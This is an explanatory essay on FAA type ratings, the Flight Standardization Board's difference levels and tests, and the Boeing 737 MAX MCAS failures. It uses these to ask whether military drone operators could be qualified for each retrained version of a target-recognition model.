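# Aircraft type ratings, differences training and the 737 MAX: could weapon operators be qualified for each retrained software version?

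## What does it mean to qualify a person on one version of a machine?

To command an airliner, a pilot needs a type rating as well as a general pilot certificate. The rating is a permanent endorsement on the certificate that allows the holder to fly one type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. But manufacturers keep changing a type for decades. The 737 that entered service in 2017 had different engines and software from the one American regulators first approved in 1967. Each time a type changes in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a detailed method to decide how much a pilot who knows the older version must learn before flying the newer one.

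A variant is a version of an aircraft that differs from others of its type but may share their type rating. The FAA usually calls this a "variation". Differences training covers only how a new variant differs from the one a pilot already flies.

Armed forces can face a similar decision. Some weapons contain machine-learning software, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to example data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A developer can retrain the model on new data and release it as a new version without changing how the operator's equipment looks. They could require operators to qualify for each version, much as pilots qualify for aircraft. Aviation has a long-established method that armed forces could copy, and a well-documented case in which that method failed, the Boeing 737 MAX.

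### Three separate approvals

The safety of an airline flight depends on an approved design, a qualified pilot and an approved training programme. People easily confuse the three approvals, partly because the same agency grants all three in the United States.

A type certificate is the approval of an aircraft's design. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of its federal regulations, the manufacturer submits the design, test reports and calculations. The FAA must then find that the aircraft meets the airworthiness rules, or that other factors make up for any rule it does not meet, and that no feature makes it unsafe for its category. A manufacturer that later changes the design must apply for a new certificate only if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have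 to check practically everything again. For smaller changes, the FAA can amend the existing certificate. According to the FAA's *Amended Type Certificate*, the amendment covers both the modification and its effect on the original design.

A type rating belongs to the pilot. The eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires one for the pilot in command of any large aircraft or jet, and of some other aircraft. The FAA's guidance on assessing new and changed aircraft, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), explains that variants under one type certificate share a type rating unless the difference in training between them reaches the highest of five levels.

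A type rating never expires, but a pilot who falls out of practice can temporarily lose the right to use it. Currency is the recent experience or practice that a qualified person needs to keep operating. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recent flight experience* (2021), for example, a pilot in command who carries passengers must normally have made three takeoffs and three landings within the preceding 90 days, in an aircraft of the same type if the aircraft requires a type rating. Because the rule applies by type, landings in an older 737 variant count towards the requirement for a newer one.

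American rules occasionally require pilots to qualify on something narrower than a type. Some aircraft have a "simplified flight controls" designation, which means roughly that there is automation between the pilot and the control surfaces. According to the eCFR, a pilot may command one of these aircraft only after flight training in that specific model and an instructor's endorsement of their proficiency in it. This is fairly close to version-specific qualification, a rule that a person may operate a system only in software versions for which they have had training and, where required, a check. However, the pilot still qualifies on a model of aircraft rather than a release of its software.

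The airline's training programme needs its own approval, which the eCFR's *Training Program* divides into two stages. The airline first submits an outline, and if it complies with the rules, the FAA grants initial approval and the airline may start teaching. The FAA then evaluates how well the training works, and grants final approval only if the airline can show that people who complete the course are adequately trained for their duties. The FAA can also order changes to an approved programme, with immediate effect in an emergency. The airline must keep its training material current for each type and, where relevant, each variant.

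These approvals depend on one another, even though they are documented separately. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), a statement of principles for highly automated aircraft, makes the manufacturer responsible for a design that is safe given the pilot behaviour the manufacturer expects. It makes the pilot responsible for flying safely with the systems the aircraft has, and the airline responsible for supporting the pilot. If an engineer assumes that a pilot will recognise a fault and correct it within a few seconds, pilots may need training to do so. If the training programme leaves the fault out, the FAA may have approved a design that depends on training pilots never received.

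### Too much training and too little

On paper, the American default is strict. If the FAA finds that a variant calls for differences training, the eCFR's *Differences training and related aircraft differences training* requires every relevant ground subject and flight manoeuvre from the initial course, except those the FAA finds unnecessary.

In practice it can remove a great deal, for good reasons. A pilot who already flies the type knows most of what the full course teaches, and simulators are scarce. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic majority staff, states that American Airlines had 24 MAX aircraft at the end of 2019 and a single MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots. If that simulator ran 20 hours a day and each pair of pilots needed just one four-hour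 session, training all of them would take 420 days, and a full course takes far more than one session.

Airlines also want their pilots to be interchangeable. In mixed fleet flying, a pilot flies two or more related variants in the same period, with training credit shared between them. For example, a pilot may fly an older 737 in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon. Separate qualifications for the two would divide an airline's 737 pilots into two groups.

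There is also a safety argument for similarity. The FAA warns of "negative transfer", in which a habit that is right in one aircraft is wrong in another, and notes that wide variation among aircraft makes pilots more expensive to qualify. Credit for similarity encourages manufacturers to build aircraft that pilots can move between safely. I think it also gives manufacturers a reason to present differences as smaller than they are.

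The harm from too little training is hard to notice beforehand, because the pilot holds a valid rating, is current, and has no reason to doubt what they know. The gap in their knowledge appears only when the aircraft does something the older variant never did. The FAA explains that pilots of automated aircraft have to predict what the systems will do early enough to intervene. A pilot who has never heard of a function cannot predict what it will do, and has to work out what is happening from the symptoms while flying the aircraft.

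Small changes also add up. Each variant may differ so little from the last that a short course seems enough, even as the differences from the aircraft the pilot first trained on keep growing. The FAA now asks evaluators to pick a comparison aircraft that shows both the largest differences and the total change over the design's life.

### What happened to the 737 MAX

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, and the FAA approved its first model by amended type certificate on 8 March 2017. Pilots of the previous generation could move to it without simulator training. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function, could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove references to MCAS from the manuals and training material, and the vast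 majority of MAX pilots did not know that the function existed. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. MCAS had activated erroneously on both flights. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after design changes and with new minimum training for pilots, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Boeing and the FAA suggested that the original certification had complied with the regulations, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took as evidence that the regulatory system was flawed.

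### A target recogniser with new software and the same screen

Suppose a small military drone carries a camera and a target recogniser, a machine-learning model that draws a box around each object it detects in the video and attaches a label such as "tank" or "truck". A human operator watches the screen and decides whether to attack. Over a summer deployment in dry, open country, the operator learns how far to trust the labels. They are reliable for armoured vehicles in the open, but late in the day, when the shadows are long, the model often labels farm tractors as military trucks. The operator learns to double-check any "truck" in the evening.

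When the unit comes home, the developer retrains the model on new imagery that includes snow and unfamiliar camouflage, and installs the new version before the next deployment. The screen and the controls stay the same. The retrained model may now identify the tractors correctly, but it can also get some cases wrong that the old one got right, and nothing on the screen shows the operator which ones. The evening habit may now be useless, and the operator may need a different one for another hour or vehicle.

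Retraining here means changing a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) with new data and then fielding the result as a new fixed version. Every drone with that version runs the same model until somebody installs another. The model may perform worse when the surroundings change, as when it snows and the model was trained only on summer images, but its parameters don't change, so testers can examine it and instructors can build a course around it.

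Continually learning software is different because its parameters keep changing in use. Two drones that were identical on Monday may behave differently by Friday, and last week's test results describe a model that no longer exists. Aviation's procedures assume that the thing being approved does not change. According to the eCFR, once a manufacturer has shown that an aircraft conforms to its design and the rules, it may not change the aircraft before presenting it for the FAA's tests unless the FAA authorises the change. Version-specific qualification could likewise cover a model that the developer retrains every month, provided it stays fixed between updates, but a weapon that learned in use would need some other safeguard.

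### Finding the differences and passing them on

For aviation's method to work for the drone operator, someone must be able to find and describe the differences that matter between one version and the next, and those who know about the differences must tell the people who need to know.

With the MAX, describing the difference was the easier part. MCAS had a name, a purpose and set conditions for activating, so a manual could have explained the basics in a paragraph. Boeing had this information, but it did not reach most pilots.

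With a retrained recogniser, a description of what changed may not exist. Retraining alters a great many parameters, and no engineer writes a new function that a manual could explain. The developer has to find the changes in behaviour by running the old and new versions on the same test images, and will learn only about the conditions in those images. Even a candid developer could leave the operator as uninformed as the MAX pilots were if, for example, nobody had thought to test tractors at dusk. A thorough comparison would help only if the developer and the commanders passed on the results, even though doing so might mean taking operators away for training and delaying an update that the unit wanted.

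## How does the FAA decide how much training a changed aircraft needs?

In 1991 the FAA first published a procedure for deciding what pilots must learn about a changed aircraft. It issued the current edition, Advisory Circular 120-53C, on 11 September 2025 to replace 120-53B. The manufacturer compares the new aircraft with an older one, lists the differences and proposes how much training each difference needs. FAA evaluators then test the proposal on pilots. The circular is guidance, and a manufacturer can ask to use another method but would still have to satisfy the binding rules on type ratings and differences training.

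A group of FAA staff called a Flight Standardization Board (FSB) evaluates the changed aircraft. It usually starts after a manufacturer applies for a new or amended type certificate. The FSB decides whether the aircraft needs its own type rating and publishes the minimum differences training in a report. FAA inspectors use the report when they approve each airline's training programme.

Much of the FSB's work concerns how the aircraft handles, because the legal definition of a type depends on handling. For pilots, section 1.1 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a type as a specific make and basic model, including any modifications that don't change its handling or flight characteristics. The word has a looser meaning when the FAA certifies aircraft. The circular's previous edition, the FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2016),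 defines it in that context as aircraft that are similar in design. A manufacturer can therefore keep a new variant on an old type certificate even if pilots need a new type rating to fly it.

Taken literally, the pilots' definition would never count an aircraft with new software as a new type if it handled as before, however much the pilot had to relearn. The FAA partly addresses this by telling the FSB to consider other factors, such as how many systems and procedures have changed and how the pilot interacts with the flight controls.

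### The manufacturer's proposal

The applicant, usually the manufacturer, first names a base aircraft, which pilots already know, and a candidate aircraft, which is new or modified. When the FSB evaluated the MAX in 2016, the base aircraft was the 737-800 and the candidate was the 737-8, the first MAX model.

The applicant then lists the differences in two tables, one for the design and one for manoeuvres. Each row describes a difference and records whether it affects flight characteristics and whether it changes a procedure. For each difference, the applicant proposes two differences levels, one for training and one for checking. The levels run from A, for which a pilot reads a bulletin, to E, for which the pilot needs a full simulator or the aircraft itself. In the FAA's sample tables, a new audio system has Level B training, and a speedbrake that the pilot can set to different positions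 has Level D because it changes how the aircraft flies.

If a difference does not affect flight safety or what a pilot needs to know or be able to do, the FSB assigns it no level and pilots need not be told about it. This is sensible, since an airliner contains thousands of parts that pilots never need to think about. But it means someone has to decide whether a difference matters before anyone decides what training it needs, and the applicant makes the first attempt. For a variant on an existing type certificate, the FAA asks the applicant to list the design features that might matter, along with its judgement of their impact and the supporting data. For features the applicant judges to have no impact, the FAA asks for supporting data "if any".

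A difference missing from the list effectively counts as a similarity. This follows from a change described in the FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-53A, Crew Qualification and Pilot Type Rating Requirements* (2007). Applicants had previously concentrated on documenting what two aircraft had in common. Under the proposal, they would document the differences and demonstrate similarity by showing that differences were absent.

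The last part of the proposal is an evaluation plan. It lists the tests, the aircraft and simulators, the dates, and how the applicant would interpret each possible result. The applicant and the FAA agree on the plan before testing starts, and the head of the FSB must accept any changes the applicant later wants to make.

### The six tests

The FSB can assess a change by analysis, without a flight test, when the change does not affect handling, makes no significant difference to systems or procedures, and needs only Level A or B training. Typical examples are raising the maximum weight, making a minor avionics upgrade, or converting a passenger aircraft to carry cargo.

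Otherwise the FSB chooses from six standard tests, numbered T1 to T6. To compare two aircraft, it needs pilots who are experienced and current on the base aircraft but untrained on the candidate. The FSB selects FAA employees and can add pilots from industry. For airliners with 30 or more passenger seats, the test pilots include airline pilots with varying experience. The FSB also considers what the pilots should not know, because a pilot already familiar with a new system could make it look easier to use than it is.

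**T1** tests functional equivalence. The FSB uses it when the applicant expects the differences to need no more than Level B. Each pilot flies a check in the base aircraft, which shows how well that pilot normally performs, and then a check in the candidate aircraft that covers the differences. If the pilots pass, the FSB assigns Level A or B, and the candidate aircraft gets the same type rating as the base aircraft or one in common with it. If they fail, the applicant generally has to go on to T2 and T3, but can get credit for the items the pilots passed. An applicant that expects to need more than Level B can skip T1.

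**T2** tests handling. The pilots fly selected normal and emergency manoeuvres in the base aircraft and then in the candidate, still without any training on it. The FSB judges how well they perform and how much harder the candidate is to fly. The applicant supplies a safety pilot, who may run checklists and set up systems but may not help with anything related to handling. If the candidate passes, the applicant moves to T3 and the level can be no higher than D. A failure means that the two aircraft handle very differently in a critical phase of flight, or that many smaller differences together require training in a full simulator or aircraft. The FSB must then assign Level E, the candidate gets a separate type rating, and the applicant moves to T5.

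T2 gives little evidence about whether an untrained pilot would understand an unfamiliar system, because the safety pilot can manage the systems. The FSB can also complete T2 by analysis, without a flight, when the aircraft's handling clearly hasn't changed significantly.

**T3: systems and training.** The pilots take the applicant's proposed differences course, so the FSB is testing the course as well as the aircraft. They then fly a check and, if they pass, go on to line-oriented flying, which imitates airline service with typical routes, weather and air traffic control. The FSB adds this phase because a check samples a pilot's knowledge only in "a limited and highly structured environment". During the line flying, it can look at the effects of pilot errors, out-of-service equipment and switching between the two aircraft.

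Passing T3 confirms Level B, C or D. If the pilots fail because the course was poor, the applicant can revise it and try again with different pilots. After a failure, the applicant can propose the same level or a higher one, but generally not a lower one. For instance, an applicant whose course fails at Level D can't propose Level C unless something substantial has changed, such as the aircraft's design or the training technology. This rule discourages applicants from repeating the test in the hope that a cheaper course will eventually pass. Repeated failures at Level D can lead to Level E and a separate type rating.

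**T4** concerns currency. The FSB sometimes requires pilots to practise a system or manoeuvre at set intervals. An applicant can use T4 to argue for a less demanding schedule, for example because a suitable simulator has become available since the FSB's report. T4 does not cover the rules on recent takeoffs and landings.

The FSB uses **T5** for an entirely new aircraft and for one that has failed T2 or T3. Pilots take the complete type rating course and then a full check, with line-oriented flying where it applies. They can train in a simulator, but they must take the type rating test in the aircraft. If they fail, the applicant has to improve the course, because T5 is the highest level.

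The **T6** test determines whether two aircraft with different type certificates are alike enough for takeoffs and landings in one to count towards currency in the other. Pilots refresh their skills in the base aircraft, then make at least three takeoffs and landings in the candidate aircraft without any training on it and without autopilot. The FAA introduced T6 in its 2007 proposal, partly to give applicants more specific criteria for weight, balance and crosswind.

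### The five levels

Each level from A to E means one thing for training and another for checking. The table gives the main conditions. The examples for Levels B and D come from the FAA's 2007 proposal.

| Level | When it applies | Training | Checking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The change is minor or obvious, and the pilot already understands systems of this kind | Reading a bulletin, handout or manual revision | None at the time, but later routine checks should include the difference | An engine mount that damps vibration differently |
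| B | The systems work in similar ways, but pilots must understand a difference that needs emphasis | A lecture, video or computer lesson | An oral or written exam, or a computer self-test | The hydraulic systems of the Boeing 757-200 and 767-200 |
| C | Pilots must practise using a particular system or doing a particular task | An interactive computer trainer, cockpit procedures trainer or similar device | A practical check in a device of the same standard | A different flight management system |
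| D | Pilots must combine several skills in real time | A device that can simulate flight manoeuvres | A partial proficiency check covering the differences | The displays and switch positions of the 767-200 and 767-400 |
| E | Only a highly realistic environment will do, usually because the handling differs significantly | One of the two highest grades of full flight simulator, or the aircraft | A full proficiency check, unless the FSB decides otherwise | An aircraft that fails T2 |

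The boundary between Levels A and B matters most for a change that pilots cannot see. At Level A, the FAA assumes that pilots who receive the information will understand it and act on it, and nobody checks at the time. Some pilots will skim the bulletin or forget it, so one condition for Level A is that safety doesn't suffer when they do. A new engine mount meets this condition. A pilot who forgot the bulletin may wonder why there is more vibration during descent, but the flight is no less safe.

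A function that could move the controls at a dangerous moment would fail the same condition, even if a single sentence could describe it. The condition therefore depends on what could happen if the pilot doesn't know about the function, however short or simple the explanation. A drone operator could apply it to a retrained target recogniser by asking what would happen if they never read the update note.

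The condition is less strict than it looks, however. The circular's summary table lists it with three others, including that the difference is self-evident once pointed out, but does not make clear whether a change must meet all four. The main text also allows Level A for differences that are obvious and easy to accommodate, such as a new engine temperature limit shown on a cockpit placard. Forgetting that limit could matter, but the placard reminds the pilot. Pilots would have no such reminder of a hidden change in behaviour, so the FSB would have much less reason to make an exception for it.

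### Reading the table for the 737

The FSB summarizes its detailed findings in a Master Differences Requirements (MDR) table, which gives the minimum levels for moving from one variant to another. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the 737 contains a good example. The details here come from a draft of its 22nd revision, which the FAA prepared in 2026 to add the 737-10.

The grid lists the aircraft a pilot already flies along the top and the aircraft the pilot is moving to down the side. For a pilot moving from a 737 Classic (the generation that includes the 737-300) with electronic flight instruments to a Classic without them, the entry is "C/B". The first letter is for training, and C means the pilot must practise on a device that can teach the instruments. The second is for checking, and B means an oral or written exam on the system is enough. The move from the original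 737 to the Next Generation, the family before the MAX, is "D/D", which requires training and a check in a device that can simulate manoeuvres.

The FSB also sets training levels for individual pieces of software and equipment. The flight management computer, which helps the crew navigate and plan the aircraft's performance, runs software versions such as U13 and U14. A pilot qualified on U13 needs only Level A training to qualify on U14, so reading about the changes is enough. A pilot moving from the 737-800 to the 737-8, where U13 is standard, needs Level B training on U13. The level applies to the change from one version to another, so a pilot starting from an earlier version may need more training to reach the same software.

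Future Air Navigation System (FANS) equipment, which provides a data link, needs Level C training. Pilots who have completed the course for the first generation, FANS 1, can qualify on FANS 2 at Level A. A new touchscreen for entering flight data also needs Level A training, which includes how to adjust the brightness and clean the screen.

In March 2019, the FSB used T1 to compare two versions of the software in the MAX's flight control computers, P11.1 and P12.1. It found them equivalent in handling and in the training that pilots needed. Civil aviation regulators can therefore evaluate a software release separately from the aircraft, and require training for pilots moving to it from a specific earlier release. This is close to what version-specific qualification would need. But engineers had changed the MAX's software deliberately, and the FSB could look for the effects of those changes.

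The levels for training and checking can differ widely. AerAware is a vision system for the 737 that shows infrared and computer-generated images on a head-worn display. The FSB assigned it "E/A", with level E for training and level A for checking. Pilots had to train in the air, but they needed no separate check, and their type rating did not change. A level E result from comparing two aircraft normally leads to a new type rating, but the FAA makes an exception for some equipment of this kind.

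### Why direction matters

Moving from one variant to another can require different training from moving back. Some Next Generation 737s have an older electronic display format, while others have a newer one with a primary flight display and a navigation display. The FAA's table lists "C/B" for going from the older format to the newer one, but "D/C" for going back. The report doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that the newer format includes aids such as an arrow that shows where the airspeed is heading. Pilots who rely on these aids must learn to fly without them, and they can practise that properly only while flying manoeuvres.

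In other cases the new aircraft is harder to learn. The FSB grades the addition of MCAS at Level B and its removal at Level A. The full move from the Next Generation to the MAX now requires some Level E training, while the move back requires only Level B. A pilot has to learn when an added function operates and how it can fail, but may only need to know that a removed function is gone.

An armed force that kept two versions of a recogniser in service would also need to grade the move between them in each direction, because an operator who returned to the older version might expect it to handle a case that only the newer one gets right.

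### How small differences add up

The FAA's draft lists more than 70 design differences between the 737-800 and the 737-8, including relocated switches, new warning lights, larger displays and different engines. All are Level A or B. Each cell in the MDR table takes the highest level from the detailed tables, so 70 differences at Level B would produce the same letter as one. The cell for this pair is higher only because of three simulator exercises listed separately in the table of manoeuvres.

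Taking the highest level works well when one difference dominates, but badly when the pilot has to keep track of many small ones. A pilot can learn one new warning light from a computer lesson, but might struggle in an emergency if several unfamiliar lights came on at once. The FAA therefore tells the FSB to consider whether the differences together need more than Level D training, even if no single one does. The FAA gives no formula, so the FSB has to judge the combined effect, and line-oriented flying in T3 is probably its best opportunity to see it.

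The choice of base aircraft also affects the total, so the FAA wants one that shows the changes over the design's whole life. But the 737 table still marks moves to the MAX from the original 737 or the Classic as "Not Evaluated", because the FSB compared the MAX with the Next Generation.

The same problem could arise within a year or two for software that a developer retrains every few months. An operator who missed three updates would need to know about the combined change, and three short notes might not describe it accurately, because the second update could undo part of the first or cause trouble only in combination with it.

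### Flying two variants at once

The minimum levels also apply to mixed fleet flying. An airline chooses a base aircraft from its fleet, usually the one its pilots qualify on first or the one it has most of. It then draws up its own table, listing how its other aircraft differ from it and how it will train pilots on each difference. An FAA inspector approves the airline's programme within the limits of the MDR table. The airline can use a more demanding training method than the MDR table requires, but not a less demanding one.

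Pilots who switch between variants can gradually forget the differences between them. The FSB recommends that pilots who fly more than one generation of 737 alternate their proficiency checks between the generations, every six months for captains and every year for other crew. When a check covers one aircraft, the airline may use a questionnaire or an oral review for related variants. The FAA may not approve such shortcuts if they would cause pilots to forget the differences over successive rounds of training.

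Some moves between versions also require supervised flying in normal service. A pilot who goes from the original 737 to the Next Generation must make at least two flights, totalling at least five hours, with an instructor or check pilot. This lets the airline notice problems that did not come up in a short test.

### Where the method can fail

The FSB depends heavily on the applicant, which knows the design best but also has a commercial interest in a short course. The applicant lists the differences, judges their impact, and proposes the levels and the tests. The FSB can reject the proposal and impose stricter requirements. It also sends its draft findings to airlines, pilots' associations and other parts of the FAA for comment. These safeguards work best when the applicant proposes too low a level for a known difference. They are much weaker when the applicant omits a difference or describes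 it misleadingly, because the reviewers may not know to ask about it. Since the 737 MAX crashes, manufacturers have had specific duties to disclose such safety-critical systems.

The FSB may do its work while engineers are still testing the aircraft, so its findings may not fit the aircraft that airlines receive. The FAA warns applicants that, in this case, the FSB may be unable to evaluate the final flight manual and may have to repeat some of its tests if the aircraft fails a reliability test.

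The FAA and the applicant agree on a small number of test pilots. In 2026, the FSB used eight pilots with between 2,600 and 35,000 hours of experience to evaluate the 737-10. It used six FAA pilots to evaluate AerAware. The FSB has no records of the experience of the pilots in any earlier 737 evaluation, including the 2016 evaluation that led to Level B training for the MAX.

Even if a handful of pilots all pass a check, many other pilots could still fail it. If 31% of all airline pilots would fail a particular check, eight pilots chosen at random would still all pass about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). With six pilots, the same is true of a failure rate of about 39%. These figures don't measure the reliability of an FSB finding, because FSB pilots are not a random sample and evaluators also learn a good deal from watching how hard the pilots have to work. But a test of this size can easily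 miss a problem that affects one pilot in ten.

The FSB judges most results against criteria it has agreed on with the applicant beforehand. This prevents either of them from changing the standard after seeing the results, but it also gives the applicant a say in what counts as success. The FSB also has some discretion to attribute a failure at Level D to one pilot's unusually poor performance. That may be fair, but with eight pilots, setting aside one result removes an eighth of the evidence, and many other pilots may struggle in the same way.

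Finally, the FSB can only test situations that somebody has thought to include. When it chooses failures for line-oriented flying, it considers how likely each one is, how serious the consequences would be and how quickly a pilot would notice. If the applicant has underestimated a failure, or assumed that pilots will correct it at once, the FSB may leave it out and never test the assumption.

### Do the levels measure the right thing?

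In *Flight Standardization Board Training Differences & Device Levels Requirements* (2021), the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), which advises the FAA, criticised the circular of the time for defining Levels A and B by the method of instruction but Levels C and D by the training device. The boundaries between levels were not always clear. Flight Standardization Board (FSB) reports sometimes named only the devices the FSB had used in its evaluation, and inspectors could take these to be the only acceptable ones. An airline might then have to use an expensive device when a simpler or newer one would teach the skill as well.

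ACT ARC recommended that the FAA first define what a pilot must know or be able to do, and then work out how realistic the training device has to be. An appendix outside the formal recommendation sketched a scale from basic knowledge at Level A, through complex knowledge and independent skills, to combined and complex skills at Levels D and E. The 2025 circular still ties Levels C, D and E to particular grades of device.

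The same appendix suggested dropping the condition that Level A information must be safe to forget. ACT ARC argued that Levels A and B should differ only in how complicated the information is. For example, a new operating limit may be vital for safety, yet pilots may be able to learn it by reading one line in a manual.

This is a reasonable point about teaching, but pilots may not read a notice even if reading it would teach them what they need. The condition currently keeps information that would be dangerous to miss out of a level that has no immediate check. The FAA could address the two concerns separately by combining Level A training with Level B checking, so that pilots read a short notice and then answer questions on it. Its rules already allow this, because the FSB sets the training and checking levels independently. The FAA kept the condition in its 2025 circular.

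### Europe and other countries

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes similar decisions using operational suitability data. The manufacturer prepares the data, which include a minimum syllabus for pilot training, and EASA approves them as part of the type certificate. In the United States, the FSB's findings appear in a report separate from the type certificate. According to ACT ARC, EASA reserves Level E for differences between separate type ratings, while the FAA has also used it for equipment such as vision systems.

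Many other countries have relied on the FAA's work. *Revisions to the Flight Standardization Board Report Template* (2019), by the FAA's ACT ARC, describes how national authorities without a process of their own treated FSB reports as credible support for their airlines' training programmes. Some authorities later adopted similar guidance and took part in joint evaluations with the FAA. ACT ARC also complained that the FAA had recently shortened the reports and written them mainly for its own staff and American airlines. Manufacturers' tables of differences contained significantly more detail, and ACT ARC wanted the reports to at least refer to them. If the FSB never learns of a difference, or decides that it doesn't matter, pilots in countries that had no part in the evaluation may also go without training on it.

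## What did MCAS do, and why was it left out of pilot training?

MCAS began as a fix for a test manoeuvre that airline pilots would rarely fly with passengers on board. In 2016 Boeing made it much more powerful and extended it to ordinary flying speeds. The FAA staff who decided what MAX pilots had to learn knew only about the original version, and their 2017 report did not mention MCAS.

### Why larger engines led to new software

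In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the company believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737 sits close to the ground because it dates from the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs. On the previous generation, the engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. To make room for the larger engines, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

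This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too high, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The problem appeared in the wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot makes a sharp, high-speed turn in a corkscrew pattern. As the pilot pulled back on the control column, the nose tended to pitch up and the column's resistance decreased. The FAA requires a smooth transition because a pilot who feels less resistance may pull further than intended.

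Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software. When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, it moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to hold the same attitude, so the column felt as it should.

This was an unusual job for the stabilizer, which normally trims the aircraft, or balances it so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. The pilot raises or lowers the nose with the elevator, a smaller hinged surface at the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer moves far enough, the elevator cannot overcome it. A review by the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, quoted by the House Committee, concluded that the FAA would probably have identified this danger if its engineers had fully understood MCAS.

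### One sensor and repeated commands

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides between flights. With the flaps retracted and the autopilot off, a falsely high reading from the sensor in use was enough to activate MCAS.

According to the FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft after the crashes, MCAS could activate repeatedly. A pilot could move the stabilizer back with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

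Each command also moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If MCAS moved it 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reversed only one degree before releasing the switch, the stabilizer would be 4.5 degrees out of position after three rounds. In simulator tests after the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators found that two activations made the control column too heavy to move if the pilot did not counter them.

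Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the column, which did not work on the MAX.

Boeing accepted a single sensor because, in its hazard assessment, it did not rate an erroneous activation as serious enough to require a second one. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it within seconds. Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to correct the errors of a function that it later asked the FAA to remove from their manuals.

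In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House Committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

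### How MCAS grew during testing

The original MCAS activated only when the angle of attack and the G-force (the extra load people feel in a tight turn) were both high. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

In early 2016 Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly when it approached a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this case and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. A likely reason is that control surfaces have less effect at lower speeds.

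According to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing, which Boeing has accepted as true, MCAS originally worked between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound). After the redesign, it worked between about Mach 0.2 and 0.8. That is nearly the whole range at which the MAX flies, including the speeds around takeoff and landing, so a faulty sensor could now set MCAS off on a routine departure.

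Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the head of the MAX programme, approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. On 13 June a test pilot flying a low-speed manoeuvre found that MCAS kept undoing his trim. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS could eventually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

At a meeting on 22 June, Boeing staff decided to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS activated, so that it would interfere less with the pilot. They also discussed a falsely high sensor reading, and concluded that other systems would react to the failure too, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that they did not need to redesign MCAS. They planned no additional flight tests.

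### The Level B goal

Boeing wanted pilots who flew the previous generation of the 737 to need no more than Level B training for the MAX. They could complete Level B training within hours, anywhere, on a computer or tablet. For Level D, an airline would have to bring them to a simulator costing millions of dollars and might lose revenue from the flights they missed. In its agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing accepted that it had set this goal mainly because cheaper training would make the MAX more attractive to airlines that already flew the 737.

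Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines also reportedly required it to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it delivered to the airline if the pilots needed simulator training.

The goal affected engineers as well as salespeople. In May 2013 Teal sent senior colleagues a list of the programme's open risks. One was that differences training might not stay at Level B and within 16 hours, and among the possible causes he listed an autopilot change that adding MCAS had made necessary. In December 2014 the chief technical pilot, whose team supplied the FAA with information about training, wrote that losing Level B would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders" and would cost Boeing tens of millions of dollars.

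These documents show that Boeing had a strong incentive and that the people involved knew about it. The incentive may not explain every later decision, because making a new variant easy to learn is also a legitimate aim.

### A new function under an old name

The 737 already had a speed trim system, which moves the stabilizer automatically when the aircraft drifts from the speed the pilot has trimmed for. MCAS was technically part of this system. In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees considered dropping the name MCAS and calling it "revised speed trim". They recorded the reason in a company database: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". New names meant changing manuals and training.

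An email of 7 June summarised their decision. If they emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact", so they would use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. They checked the plan with a Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf, and that employee agreed.

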